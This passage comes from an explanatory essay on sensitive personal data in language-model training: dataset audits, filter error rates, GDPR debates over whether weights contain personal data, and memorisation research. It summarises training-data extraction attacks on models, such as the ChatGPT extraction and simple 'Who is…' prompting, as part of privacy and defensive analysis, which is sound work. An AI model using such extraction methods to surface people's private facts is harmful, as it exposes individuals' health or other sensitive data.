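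Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited a random thousandth of the CommonPool dataset, or 12.8 million image-caption pairs. They ran Presidio on the captions and on any writing visible in the images, searched for keywords, and checked the hits by hand because Presidio kept mistaking random strings for identity numbers. They found 142 pairs that linked a full name to a religion, race or sexual orientation. Some concerned celebrities, but one showed a secondary-school student at a queer event and came from a news article for which the student had been interviewed. Another picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with a caption giving the child's full name and condition.

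Multiplying by a thousand gives a rough estimate of 142,000 such links to religion, race or sexual orientation in the whole dataset. The true number is probably higher, because the audit covered only English and used a short list of keywords.

Résumés were a particularly rich source. A keyword search led to 3,634 images, of which 805 showed legible résumés or cover letters that weren't obviously fake. The researchers matched 168 of these to a real person's public profile, and some of the 168 disclosed a disability, a religion or a criminal record. From these matches, the researchers estimated that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of people with an online presence.

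The face-blurring tool had a recall of about 91% in the creators' own test, but it still missed faces in many images. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector on 100,000 random images and confirmed by eye that 854 contained human faces although the blurring tool had found none. That corresponds to 100 to 119 million images in the full dataset, most of them with very small faces.

These counts don't apply directly to a text corpus, which has no faces and far more words per item. But many text corpora come from the same crawls, and the audit found sensitive facts even after the creators had made some effort to clean the data.

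### What happens at ten billion documents

An illustrative calculation shows how good a filter would have to be. Suppose that a corpus has 10 billion documents and that 0.1% of them, or 10 million, contain a sensitive fact about an identifiable person. The estimate of 8,000 targets in 2.61 million Japanese texts would put the share nearer 0.3%, so this assumption isn't alarmist. Give the filter 95% recall, and let it wrongly flag 1% of harmless documents:

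$$\text{targets missed} = 10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.05 = 500{,}000$$

$$\text{harmless documents lost} = 9{,}990{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \approx 100{,}000{,}000$$

The filter leaves half a million target documents in the corpus. It removes roughly 109 million documents, and fewer than one in eleven of those is a target, even though the filter classifies 99% of all documents correctly.

The developer could have a large language model check everything flagged, as Minamoto and colleagues suggest. Suppose the model clears nine-tenths of the harmless documents but wrongly clears a tenth of the targets. The number of harmless documents removed falls to about 10 million, but the number of targets left in the corpus almost triples, to 1.45 million. A second check can only restore documents, so it can improve precision but not recall. To catch more targets, the developer has to flag more documents at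 the start.

### What deleting too much would cost

Losing 100 million documents would remove only 1% of this corpus, and developers routinely discard far more than that for poor quality. But the damage depends on which documents are lost. A filter for illnesses, beliefs and crimes makes most of its mistakes on text about those subjects, as the Japanese results show, so the losses would fall heavily on patients' accounts of treatment, reporting on trials and advice for disabled people. A model trained on the remaining documents might know less about living with HIV than about almost any other subject of comparable importance.

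A filter can also do harm when it correctly identifies sensitive data, as with facts about politicians. A prime minister's party membership reveals a political opinion, and a model trained without such facts would be of little use for questions about current affairs. The exception for public data often covers these facts, but a filter usually cannot determine from a sentence whether the politician disclosed them. Recent history raises the same problem because many of the people involved are still alive.

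A strict filter would also remove a larger share of text by and about minorities, including biographies of Muslim, gay or disabled people and what they write about themselves. "She is a Muslim writer" contains special-category data, while "She is a writer" does not. People who belong to the majority religion mention it less often because readers take it for granted.

Masking would avoid some of this. A program can replace the name with a placeholder and keep the medical information, instead of deleting the page. But masking every name would affect many documents, since name recognition found a person in about 40% of the Japanese texts. The developer would also have to exempt public figures somehow, and masking Novak's name would still leave "at number 12" in place.

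### What developers disclose about their filters

Open projects publish the most, and their descriptions reveal how little filtering aims at special-category data. Apertus, an open Swiss model whose makers advertise compliance as one of its main features, is the best example. According to its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), the team filtered its training data in three ways that bear on compliance:

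- They removed text from sites that had told AI crawlers to stay away as of January 2025, even if the crawl was from years earlier. They checked the robots.txt files, in which sites give such instructions, of up to a million English and a million other domains. This cost about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. If a site had no such file, they treated its text as usable.
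- They used regular expressions to replace email addresses, IP addresses and IBANs with markers. They left mathematical text and computer code alone, where such patterns cause many false alarms.
- They scored documents in nine languages for toxicity and dropped the worst 5% in each. Japanese was not among the nine.

None of these measures would keep the neighbour's post out of the training data. The post contains no email address or account number, and it reads as a plain statement rather than an insult. Applying opt-outs retroactively goes further than most developers do, but it follows the wishes of whoever runs the forum, and Novak doesn't run it. The report describes no filter for health, religion or the other special categories.

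Other open corpora follow a similar pattern, according to Minamoto and colleagues. Dolma's developers used regular expressions to find personal data because of the English corpus's size, three trillion tokens. Common Corpus's developers used Presidio with extra patterns and replaced what they found. For the later Dolma 3, developers used language models to look for personal data, but only in certain parts of the corpus, such as PDF documents. This method may also remove sensitive facts attached to the personal data.

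*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what several companies behind the leading commercial models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had published about filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None explained precisely what it had filtered, how, how much it had removed, or how it had checked the result. Those statements concerned harmful material in general. To judge whether a company had made reasonable efforts to exclude diagnoses, an outsider would need at least the filter's recall on a sample of real web pages, for each category and language, and the threshold the company chose.

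### Why a whole subject is easier to remove

O'Brien and colleagues show that filtering can work very well for a different kind of target, the biology relevant to making weapons. They trained several language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch to test whether filtering could produce a model with little knowledge of this subject.

Their filter had two stages. A language model extracted technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, and a program then searched the training data for those terms. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. The rest could go to a classifier trained to separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted every document the term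 search had flagged, more than 8% of the total.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They did much worse on dangerous biology, scoring at the level of random guessing in one test format. They still fell short of the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. Safeguards that other researchers had added after training usually failed within a few hundred steps.

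However, the filtered models could use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a web search would.

The result is encouraging for the facts that a filter does catch, because a model cannot memorise a sentence that was never in its training data, although it may still infer or invent the same fact. But sensitive personal facts are harder to find than dangerous virology, which has a specialised vocabulary that ordinary pages rarely use. The post about Novak consists of a name, an address and a common abbreviation, each of which appears on millions of harmless pages.

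A missed document also matters more when the filter is meant to remove sensitive personal facts. A model needs many documents to learn a branch of biology, so it learns little from the few that a filter misses. But each diagnosis is a complete disclosure by itself, so a filter that catches ten million others does not protect Novak if it misses hers. O'Brien and colleagues could also delete harmless virology papers because their models did not need to be good at virology, whereas a general-purpose chatbot needs to know about illness, religion and crime.

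### The PPC's four steps and the European ban

Filtering looks fairly adequate under the PPC's 2023 notice to OpenAI. A developer can make the "necessary" efforts during collection by excluding patient forums, court databases and similar sites, and can document which sites it excluded. Following robots.txt alone would be a weak response to the notice, because robots.txt reflects site owners' preferences.

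The duty to reduce what remains "as far as possible" requires more than developers currently do. A developer that searches only for emails and account numbers falls far short of it, since better tools exist. Minamoto and colleagues estimate that the classifier needing the least computing power could process 184 million texts within a day on eight processor cores, while ModernBERT would need more than a month on eight graphics chips. At ModernBERT's speed, 10 billion texts would occupy about 435 graphics chips for a little over a month, which is a small expense for a company that trains large models. Cost is therefore a poor excuse for leading developers, though a university or start-up might fairly cite it.

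Deleting sensitive information once the company has discovered it is technically simple, but the notice doesn't explain what counts as discovery. If a classifier gives the neighbour's post a score of 0.4 and the company deletes only texts above 0.5, the company has a record suggesting that the post may be sensitive and has chosen not to check it. The safest course is to delete everything with a moderately high score, even though some harmless texts will be lost.

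Requests to stop collecting from a particular site are the easiest to carry out, because a program can match web addresses exactly. But blocking one site doesn't keep out copies hosted elsewhere. Hong and colleagues found that 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site. They also describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier image dataset, and asked for their removal. One of its creators replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible, since the dataset contained only links. Under the PPC's notice, OpenAI would have needed a legitimate reason to give that answer.

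On the strict reading of the GDPR, even a perfect filter comes too late, because the crawler has already collected the page. If a court accepted a check before storage, each sensitive fact the filter missed would still be a separate breach. The filter would also have to catch facts that a page implies without stating, which the Japanese classifiers were never trained to find. Even with 99.9% recall, far higher than any measured on sensitive facts so far, the filter would leave 10,000 sensitive facts in the illustrative corpus.

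## Do trained weights contain sensitive personal data?

Every filter misses some sensitive facts, so a developer has to assume that it will train on a few of them. If training on the neighbour's sentence about Hana Novak leaves her diagnosis in the finished weights, Article 9 of the GDPR also binds every company that downloads the model. Otherwise, keeping or sharing the weights does not by itself breach Article 9. Japan's new exception similarly covers only models that keep no link to individuals.

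### Hamburg's argument from tokens

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by the Hamburg data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI), makes the best-known case that weights contain no personal data. Its argument starts with the tokeniser, which typically splits the name Mia Müller into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these fragments is about anyone, and the full name appears nowhere in the model. Training only adjusts how the fragments relate to each other. After "Mü", for example, "ller" becomes more likely than "he", which would form *Mühe* ("effort"). The commissioner considered this a fact about the German language rather than about any particular Mia Müller.

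The CJEU has classed IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of those points to or describes a person, and the commissioner thinks a token does neither. Denmark's authority had also concluded in 2023 that a model is not personal data. It compared a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only aggregated results.

If this is right, Novak can make demands only about a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and cannot ask anyone to erase her diagnosis from the model. The GDPR would not apply to a company storing a model on its server, and the company could use the model even if the developer had trained it unlawfully. In the commissioner's view, the training itself must still comply with the GDPR.

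The token argument is seriously flawed because an ordinary text file also breaks Mia Müller's name into pieces. The file stores a number for each letter, and none of those numbers is about her, yet it clearly contains her name because a program can reassemble it. So whether a model's weights contain personal data depends on whether the model can do something similar. The commissioner's example is an easy case, because "ller" often follows "Mü" in German. No pattern of the language would explain why a model made "HIV" by far the most probable continuation of "Hana Novak at number 12 has".

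The commissioner also pointed out that, unlike encrypted files, weights have no key that restores the complete training data. That is true, but the GDPR protects single facts, so the weights would contain personal data if someone could recover even one sentence about a person.

The paper's second argument is better. According to the CJEU, information is personal only if someone can identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The commissioner thought that extracting training text usually doesn't meet this test. Extraction takes expertise and time, the attacker needs the original training data to check that an answer is genuine, and defeating a developer's safeguards might be a crime in Germany. A model can also produce a true statement by coincidence. These points may all be correct, but experiments are needed to determine how hard extraction is and how often coincidence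 explains the result.

Hamburg's commissioner later reportedly gave up this position, but others still hold it. *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen verhältnismäßig und risikobasiert umsetzen* (2025), an entry by the German industry federation (BDI) in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that language models store no data.

A Munich court has dealt with a related problem in copyright law. The title of a journal article on the ruling, *München I*, describes unlawful reproduction through memorisation in a language model as well as through the model's output. That would make little sense if weights could hold only general patterns. The analogy is limited because copyright mainly protects the wording of a work, whereas Novak's diagnosis is the same however a model phrases it. Also, the works that a model can recite are usually ones that many websites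 have copied.

### The European authorities' test

In September 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that it is not, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the model's weights, even though it no longer looks like the original text.

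Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if, for every person whose data the developer used, the likelihood that someone extracts the data directly from the weights is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that someone obtains them through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time, available technology and who has access to the model. A model that only a company's employees can use may therefore need less protection than one that anybody can download.

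Authorities must also consider direct access to the weights, against which a filter on a chatbot's answers is no protection.

The developer has to support a claim that its model is anonymous with documents on its sources, filters, training methods and tests. If an authority still cannot confirm that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. According to the EDPB, the GDPR does not apply to the operation of an anonymous model, so unlawful training should not affect its later use. If personal data remain in the weights, a company that adopts the model has to check whether the developer trained it lawfully.

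The words "for any data subject" make the test very strict. The law firm Clyde & Co notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2025) that a model could lose its anonymity because of a single public figure whose data are easier to obtain than everybody else's. A chatbot that can name a country's president and the president's birthplace probably fails the test for that reason alone. The EDPB also wrote that a model designed to answer questions about specific people using personal data from its training cannot be anonymous. On this reading, nearly every general-purpose model is personal data.

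That conclusion does not settle much about *sensitive* data, because the opinion expressly does not analyse Article 9. It only restates three points that authorities should take into account: the ban itself, the CJEU's narrow reading of the exception for public data, and the rule that one sensitive item can bring a whole mixed dataset under the ban.

The president's birthplace is not sensitive, and the president has almost certainly made any party membership public. But no exception covers Novak's diagnosis.

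If an authority applied the rule on mixed datasets to weights, one recoverable diagnosis could make the entire model unlawful. The rule concerns bulk collection, so it fits a developer poorly, because a developer creates the weights instead of collecting them. It fits better for a company that downloads a finished model, since that company obtains everything in the weights together and cannot remove one fact beforehand. The EDPB did not say whether it meant the rule to apply to weights.

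### Data that are personal for one company and not another

The CJEU added a complication in September 2025 with *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, took charge of Spain's Banco Popular in 2017. According to *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, the SRB sent comments from affected shareholders to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form and did not mention the transfer in its privacy statement.

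The Court confirmed what Chiara (2025) calls the "relative approach". The same data can be personal for the organisation that knows who they describe and anonymous for a recipient that has no reasonable way to find out. But the Court rejected the SRB's argument that it therefore had no duty to tell shareholders about the transfer. That duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and the comments were personal for the SRB at that time.

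Under the relative approach, a language model's weights might contain personal data for a developer that has kept the training text, but not for a firm that uses the model to sort invoices. The approach would help less with Novak than with a coded medical record. Deloitte would have needed extra information to connect the comments with names, but the neighbour's post includes Novak's name and address, so anyone who gets the sentence out of the model also learns who it is about.

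The relative approach also offers little to developers that publish their weights. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain that data must be anonymous to everyone for whom they are supposed to be anonymous. They cite a case about a press release, in which the CJEU had to consider what investigative journalists could find out, because the release was meant for journalists. By the same logic, a developer that offers its weights to everyone has to consider what researchers who specialise in extracting data could find out. The guidelines may still change, since the public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

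*Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the law firm VISCHER, had already proposed judging a model from the perspective of the people who write its inputs and those who have access to its outputs. The same weights might then contain health data when used by Novak's neighbours, who know her name and address, but not when used by a company that has never heard of her.

### What it means to memorise a sentence

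Apart from Hamburg's token argument, all these positions depend on what people can get out of a model. Researchers call memorisation *verbatim* if the model can reproduce a passage word for word, and *extractable* if someone can obtain the passage by querying the model. Whether someone can do so depends on what they already know. For example, the prompt "Hana Novak at number 12 has" might produce the diagnosis when "Tell me about Hana Novak" does not.

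*Probabilistic* memorisation is the probability that the model produces the passage in response to a given prompt, so it is a matter of degree. This definition suits chatbots, which usually pick each token partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (2026), by Bortnikov and Gosten of Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI), lists a measure of this kind among the practical ways to assess a model. The measure estimates how likely someone is to obtain a target text within a set number of attempts.

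If one query succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. The chance that $n$ independent queries all fail is $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one success in } n \text{ queries}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose that one in a thousand of a model's answers includes Novak's illness, so $p = 0.001$. Someone who asks once will almost certainly not see it. If they use a program to send the question 1,000 times, the probability of seeing it at least once is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. After 3,000 queries, it is 95%.

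But the same thousand answers may also have attributed diabetes, cancer and perfect health to Novak, so the person asking could see the right answer without knowing it was true. The model reveals her diagnosis only if it names HIV noticeably more often for her than for other people with similar names and addresses. The EDPB's draft guidelines support this reading, since their test is whether a technique's answers are precise and reliable enough for someone to single out a person and treat them differently. A good measurement therefore needs a comparison group, which many early experiments lacked.

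### The first extraction experiments

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out passages that it seemed to have memorised. They found hundreds that matched the training data word for word, including names and contact details, as KC and colleagues recount. According to Nolte and colleagues, a 2022 study by Carlini and others found that models memorise more if they are larger, if a text appears more often in the training data, and if the prompt includes more of the text.

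In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, a finished commercial product, and reported that this cost about 200 dollars. HmbBfDI replied that the figure covered only the queries, not the expertise, the working time or the effort of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

That is a fair point about research, because researchers have to prove that a passage comes from the training data, but a neighbour who is curious about Novak doesn't. Extraction can also be much simpler than in these experiments. Pesch (2025), in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, observes that chatbot users can obtain training data with a prompt as basic as "Who is…". This probably works best for people who have a lot written about them on the web.

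Nolte and colleagues cite estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data verbatim. A model is too small to retain all of it. Bortnikov and Gosten give the example of the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes. At roughly four bytes per token, the text takes up 60 terabytes, more than 400 times as much. So the model cannot hold a recoverable copy of most sentences. It could still hold a statement about any one person, however, since a statement like the one about Novak is only a few dozen bytes long.

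### Invented people in Hubble

Outsiders who experiment on commercial models rarely know how often a fact appeared in the training data, or whether the model could have guessed it without seeing it there. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training their own models and adding the facts to the training data themselves.

The researchers trained models with one billion or eight billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English web text. For each combination, they trained one model on the web text alone and another on the same text with extra passages mixed in. They randomly assigned each passage to appear 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, or to be left out for comparison. They also deleted 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the passages, so that these counts would be accurate. The additions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

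Some of the added passages were biographies of invented people, each with nine details such as a nationality, a birthday and a random identification number. The researchers then tested how well an attacker who knew part of a biography could identify the rest. With the larger model trained on the smaller corpus, an attacker who knew most of a biography could identify the missing details with almost 100% accuracy, even if the biography was repeated only 16 times in training. Accuracy was much lower when the attacker knew only the name.

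These results are hard to reconcile with Hamburg's first thesis. The people are fictional, so the model can only have learned about them from the planted biographies, and its near-perfect accuracy is far beyond what guessing could achieve, so the information must be in the weights. The results also partly fit Hamburg's second argument, because an attacker who knows little about the target obtains much less information.

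At the same number of repetitions, the model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised much less than the one trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on a text's share of the corpus. If that relationship held exactly at larger scales, 16 copies in the 100-billion-token corpus would correspond to 2,400 copies in the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3. The true number may be far lower, because they also found that larger models memorise a text after fewer repetitions, and the leading models are many times larger than theirs.

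A developer cannot assume that a fact mentioned only once in the training data has no effect on the weights. On several sets of test questions, models became measurably more accurate after training on a question and its answer just once. The improvement is an average over many questions, and it does not mean that a person could reliably extract any one of them.

Whether a test finds memorisation also depends on what it measures. The larger model gave Wikipedia passages that appeared four times a higher probability than it otherwise would have, but a test for word-for-word reproduction detected memorisation only from 16 copies. A developer that checked only for verbatim output could therefore report no memorisation in a model that had retained something.

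The researchers also trained models on biographies that they reworded at each repetition. An attacker who knew only a person's name did better against the larger of these models than against the one trained on exact copies, at least when there were many repetitions. Varied wording seems to make the model learn the fact itself rather than a particular string of words. This is a risk for people who are the subject of gossip, because gossip spreads in many different words.

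Wei and colleagues also planted conversations under random usernames, the closest thing in their study to forum posts. Each speaker had a persona, a set of invented traits that came through in the conversation. When the models had to match a username to one of ten personas, they did little better than the 10% expected from guessing. They did better at matching a persona to one of ten usernames, with a best result of 34% for conversations that appeared 64 times. The models had memorised the conversations but often failed to connect speakers with traits that the text only implied. A model therefore appears less likely to reveal an illness that a post implies than one it states, although Article 9 probably covers both.

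### Famous people and less famous ones

Hubble used artificial biographies and controlled how often they were repeated. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) instead studied real people, using a dataset called WikiMem built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The paper tested 15 models, with 410 million to 70 billion weights, on 200 people. Half were well known and half less so, based on page views, article length and the number of languages in which Wikipedia covers them.

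Staufer tested five facts about each person: occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship. Staufer wrote each fact in eleven different ways and compared the probability the model assigned to the true answer with the probabilities it assigned to 100 false ones. Many such facts are easy to guess. For example, a person called Giulia Rossi probably speaks Italian. Staufer therefore corrected the scores for what the model would predict about an unspecified person and about people with similar-looking names.

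Results for three of the models show the effect of fame. The percentages come from a strict measure that requires the true answer to come first consistently across the different wordings.

| Model | Facts memorised about well-known people | Facts memorised about lesser-known people | Lesser-known people with no memorised facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 38.8% | 22.4% | 3 of 100 |
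| Mistral 7B | 29.0% | 13.5% | 23 of 100 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion weights | 19.4% | 6.9% | 46 of 100 |

All the models contained much more information about the well-known group. Larger models did not always contain more facts, but they tended to have higher confidence in the facts they contained. Mistral Small did unusually badly for its size, and Staufer suspects that its developer filtered or deduplicated the training data.

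The strict measure may be the wrong one for legal purposes, because someone who wants a fact about a person can try several wordings and needs only one to work. When Staufer counted a fact as memorised if any wording succeeded, the smaller Llama model's memorisation rate for well-known people rose above 80% for every kind of fact. The EDPB's test covers the means that people are reasonably likely to use, and rephrasing a question is surely one of them.

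Two of Staufer's results show how a test can mislead. Fine-tuned models generally scored higher than the same models before fine-tuning, but their scores for sex or gender fell close to zero. Staufer suggests that developers may have added safety restrictions for this attribute. If so, testing only the fine-tuned version would reveal more about the restrictions than about the weights. Giving a model extra true facts about a person also lowered the scores, whereas extra details had helped the attackers in Hubble. This is probably because the Hubble attackers supplied text in the same form the model had seen in training, while Staufer's facts came from a database and may not have matched any training text.

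Everyone in WikiMem has a Wikidata entry, so even the "lesser-known" people are more public than most of the population. None of the five facts is a diagnosis, a religion or a conviction. The study shows that models have learned ordinary facts about moderately obscure people, but not how much they have learned about the illnesses of people hardly anyone has written about.

### What this means for the forum post

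If the neighbour's post appeared only on one local forum, a current model probably could not complete it. The post would be one short, unrepeated text among trillions of tokens, and training data about other people called Hana Novak would make other continuations more likely. This is an inference from experiments on smaller models and more public people, because no study described here has tested private diagnoses that appear once in a corpus of that size.

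The inference changes if the post spreads. Suppose other residents discuss it in their own words, a gossip site reports on it, and several automated sites copy both. Each retelling strengthens the connection between Novak and HIV, and varied wordings may strengthen it more than exact copies would. She would still be a private person in the ordinary sense, but the training data about her would be close to what exists for a minor celebrity.

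The people best placed to extract the diagnosis are also those whose knowledge of it could hurt her most. Unlike a stranger, an employer, a landlord or another neighbour may have reason to ask about her, and may already know her name, address and occupation. The attackers in Hubble did much better when they already had such details.

In July 2025, BfDI opened a public consultation on personal data in AI models and warned that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data (BfDI, 2025). Bortnikov and Gosten report that 27% of the consultation's answers on extraction risk called it low, partly on the grounds that models would reveal data only about public figures, who have different expectations of privacy. Another 37% called the risk real or high. Developers often use the public-figure argument, and fame does make a large difference. But a few retellings of a story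 on the web do not make its subject a public figure, and Article 9 has no exception for people who become known against their will.

### Which legal test fits the evidence

These experiments contradict Hamburg's claim that no language model contains personal data. Models reproduce details about invented people that they could have learned only in training, and they distinguish real people from others with similar names. The opposite claim, that every model contains the data of everyone in its training set, is just as hard to defend. A model is far too small to hold all that data, and Staufer could find no trace of many facts about lesser-known people.

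The EDPB's test fits the evidence better because it depends on what people can obtain from a particular model. Two-thirds of respondents to the German consultation preferred a similar judgement based on risk, while a sixth thought that language models are always anonymous and a sixth that they never are. Pesch regards publicly available general-purpose models as personal data, but accepts that some models with extractable data could count as anonymous if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the people concerned.

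The weakness of the EDPB's test is that one person's data decide the status of the entire model. That may work for deciding whether the GDPR applies at all, but it is a crude way to apply Article 9, since being able to extract the president's birthplace from a model does not show that the model contains Novak's diagnosis. Regulators would do better to treat the weights as containing health data about Novak only if someone could reasonably obtain *her* health data from them. This fits the GDPR's definition of personal data as information relating to a person, and it avoids both extremes. The developer would also remain responsible for a diagnosis that could be extracted but has not been yet. KC and colleagues take a similar middle position. They regard memorisation as processing that needs a legal justification, and they consider the harm more serious the easier it is to obtain the information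 outside its original context.

### Proving that a likelihood is insignificant

The EDPB did not set a numerical threshold for "insignificant", and a developer would struggle to prove that its model met one.

If a tester asks a model about Novak's health 1,000 times and never sees the diagnosis, that is only weak evidence that the model won't produce it. If $p$ were 0.003, the chance that all 1,000 queries would fail is $0.997^{1000}$, or about 5%. So the tester can be 95% confident only that $p$ is below roughly 0.003, and if it were 0.003, another 1,000 queries would have a 95% chance of producing the diagnosis at least once. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need about three million failed queries, and these would cover only one person and one wording of the question.

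A developer can avoid most of this work because it has the weights. It can enter a prompt and calculate the probability of a particular answer by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. But the result applies only to that prompt and answer, and people can ask about Novak in countless ways. The developer also needs to know what to look for, and if it had known about the post, it should have deleted the post before training.

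Planting invented facts is a better approach, and few developers could give a regulator stronger evidence about people they cannot name. Following the Hubble method, a developer could, for example, add 10,000 invented people with invented illnesses to its training data, mention each person once, and then try to extract every illness. If every attempt failed, the developer could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in 10,000 such people were at risk from the attacks it had tried.

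It would still fall short of the EDPB's standard, which applies to every individual. The filter in the earlier illustration missed half a million documents with sensitive facts. At a risk of three in 10,000, someone could extract facts about up to 150 people, and the developer would not know who they were. Planted facts may also differ from real ones, because real people have namesakes, relatives and other traces on the web.

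Any such result also depends on which attacks the tester thought of. The EDPB warns that a successful test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks it covered, and Wei and colleagues describe their measurements as lower bounds on what a model has memorised. Someone who later invents a better attack can try it on weights that people have already downloaded. In the German consultation, 28% of the answers about methods for estimating extraction risk described the methods as uninformative about anonymity, and another 28% stated that no tool could identify every risk.

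Developers bear the burden of proof, so the uncertainty counts against them. Pesch wants regulators to insist on this and to demand reproducible research from companies instead of assertions. A company may be able to make a convincing case for a small model with a narrow purpose and carefully chosen training data. For a general-purpose model trained on the web, it can at best show that the average risk is low. An authority that accepted this risk as "insignificant" would have to accept that a few people like Novak might be exceptions without anyone being able to tell them.

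## Can training be made to memorise less?

A developer can try to make a model memorise fewer diagnoses even if it cannot tell whose diagnoses the model has memorised. It can delete repeated text before training, leave some tokens out of the training signal, or add noise to each weight update. Unlike a filter, these methods do not require anyone to recognise the neighbour's post about Hana Novak as sensitive.

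### Deleting repeated text

Web crawls contain many duplicate passages. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found one 61-word sentence about wedding design more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) showed that the rate at which a model regenerates a passage rises faster than the number of copies, so deleting half of the copies should reduce regeneration by more than half.

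To find passages repeated word for word, Lee and colleagues joined the whole dataset into one long string and sorted every position in it alphabetically by the text that begins there. For "banana", the sorted list begins with "a", "ana" and "anana". Sorting puts identical passages next to each other, so a program only has to compare neighbouring entries. Comparing every page with every other would take far too long. The program then deletes the repeats of any passage of at least 50 tokens.

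Many pages are almost identical, such as a news article that several sites print under different headlines. A technique called MinHash finds these. It breaks each page into overlapping runs of five tokens and defines the similarity $s$ of two pages as the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in both pages together. The program estimates this from short numerical signatures of the pages. With the settings that Lee and colleagues chose, it picks out a pair for closer checking with probability

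$$1-(1-s^{20})^{450}.$$

The probability is 99.5% for pages with a similarity of 0.8, about 30% at 0.7, and only 0.04% at 0.5.

Lee and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion weights on C4, with and without deduplication, and generated 100,000 texts from each without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.9% of the tokens a model produced came from long passages copied from its training text. Deduplicating the data reduced this to 0.19% with MinHash and 0.14% with word-for-word matching, and the models were no worse at predicting ordinary new text.

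Deduplication has helped other models less. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), the paper that described the attack on ChatGPT, found that deduplicating the training data of Pythia, a family of open models, only slightly reduced the total amount of text that researchers could extract. The paper attributes this to deduplication that was too coarse.

The neighbour's sentence is only about a dozen tokens long, far below the 50-token minimum. If twenty sites quoted it on otherwise different pages, neither method would remove it. Lowering the minimum to a dozen tokens would delete many stock phrases and leave gaps in ordinary documents. Lee and colleagues warn that deduplication is not enough to remove medical records.

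Longer passages can also survive if a few words differ between copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, planted artificial 100-token passages in the training data of four small models, together with altered copies. An altered copy with ten tokens replaced added 60–65% as much to memorisation of the original as an exact copy did. With fifty tokens replaced, it still added 13–19% as much.

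Such near-copies are common. Shilov and colleagues looked at passages that occurred about 1,000 times each in SlimPajama, a corpus whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. On average, each passage also had roughly 4,000 near-copies that differed from it by no more than 14 edits. Deleting exact repeats of 50 tokens would still leave thousands of looser matches.

Shilov and colleagues tested whether a model had memorised a particular passage, and found that full paraphrases had only 13–34% of the effect of an exact copy. Most of that effect seemed to come from words the paraphrases shared with the original. The Hubble experiments appear to conflict with this, since rewording a biography made its details easier to recover from a name, but those experiments tested whether attackers could pick out the right fact about a person. That test is closer to what Article 9 protects.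 Deduplication is therefore better at preventing a model from reproducing the neighbour's post than at preventing it from learning the same fact from a dozen retellings.

The order of the training data also affects memorisation. Wei and colleagues planted text at different stages of training and found that models can forget sensitive passages that do not appear again. They suggest putting sensitive data early in training. A developer that can identify sensitive passages should delete them instead, but it could place whole high-risk sources, such as local forums, early in training.

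### Leaving tokens out of the training signal

In ordinary training, the model learns to predict every token in a passage, so it can learn to recite the passage from beginning to end. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed a loss that skips some tokens:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_i G_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

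Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. $G_i$ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens that are not skipped. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context for later ones, but training does not adjust the weights to predict them. To reproduce the passage, the model must predict each skipped token without having been trained to predict it there, and one wrong prediction usually makes the rest of the text diverge from the original.

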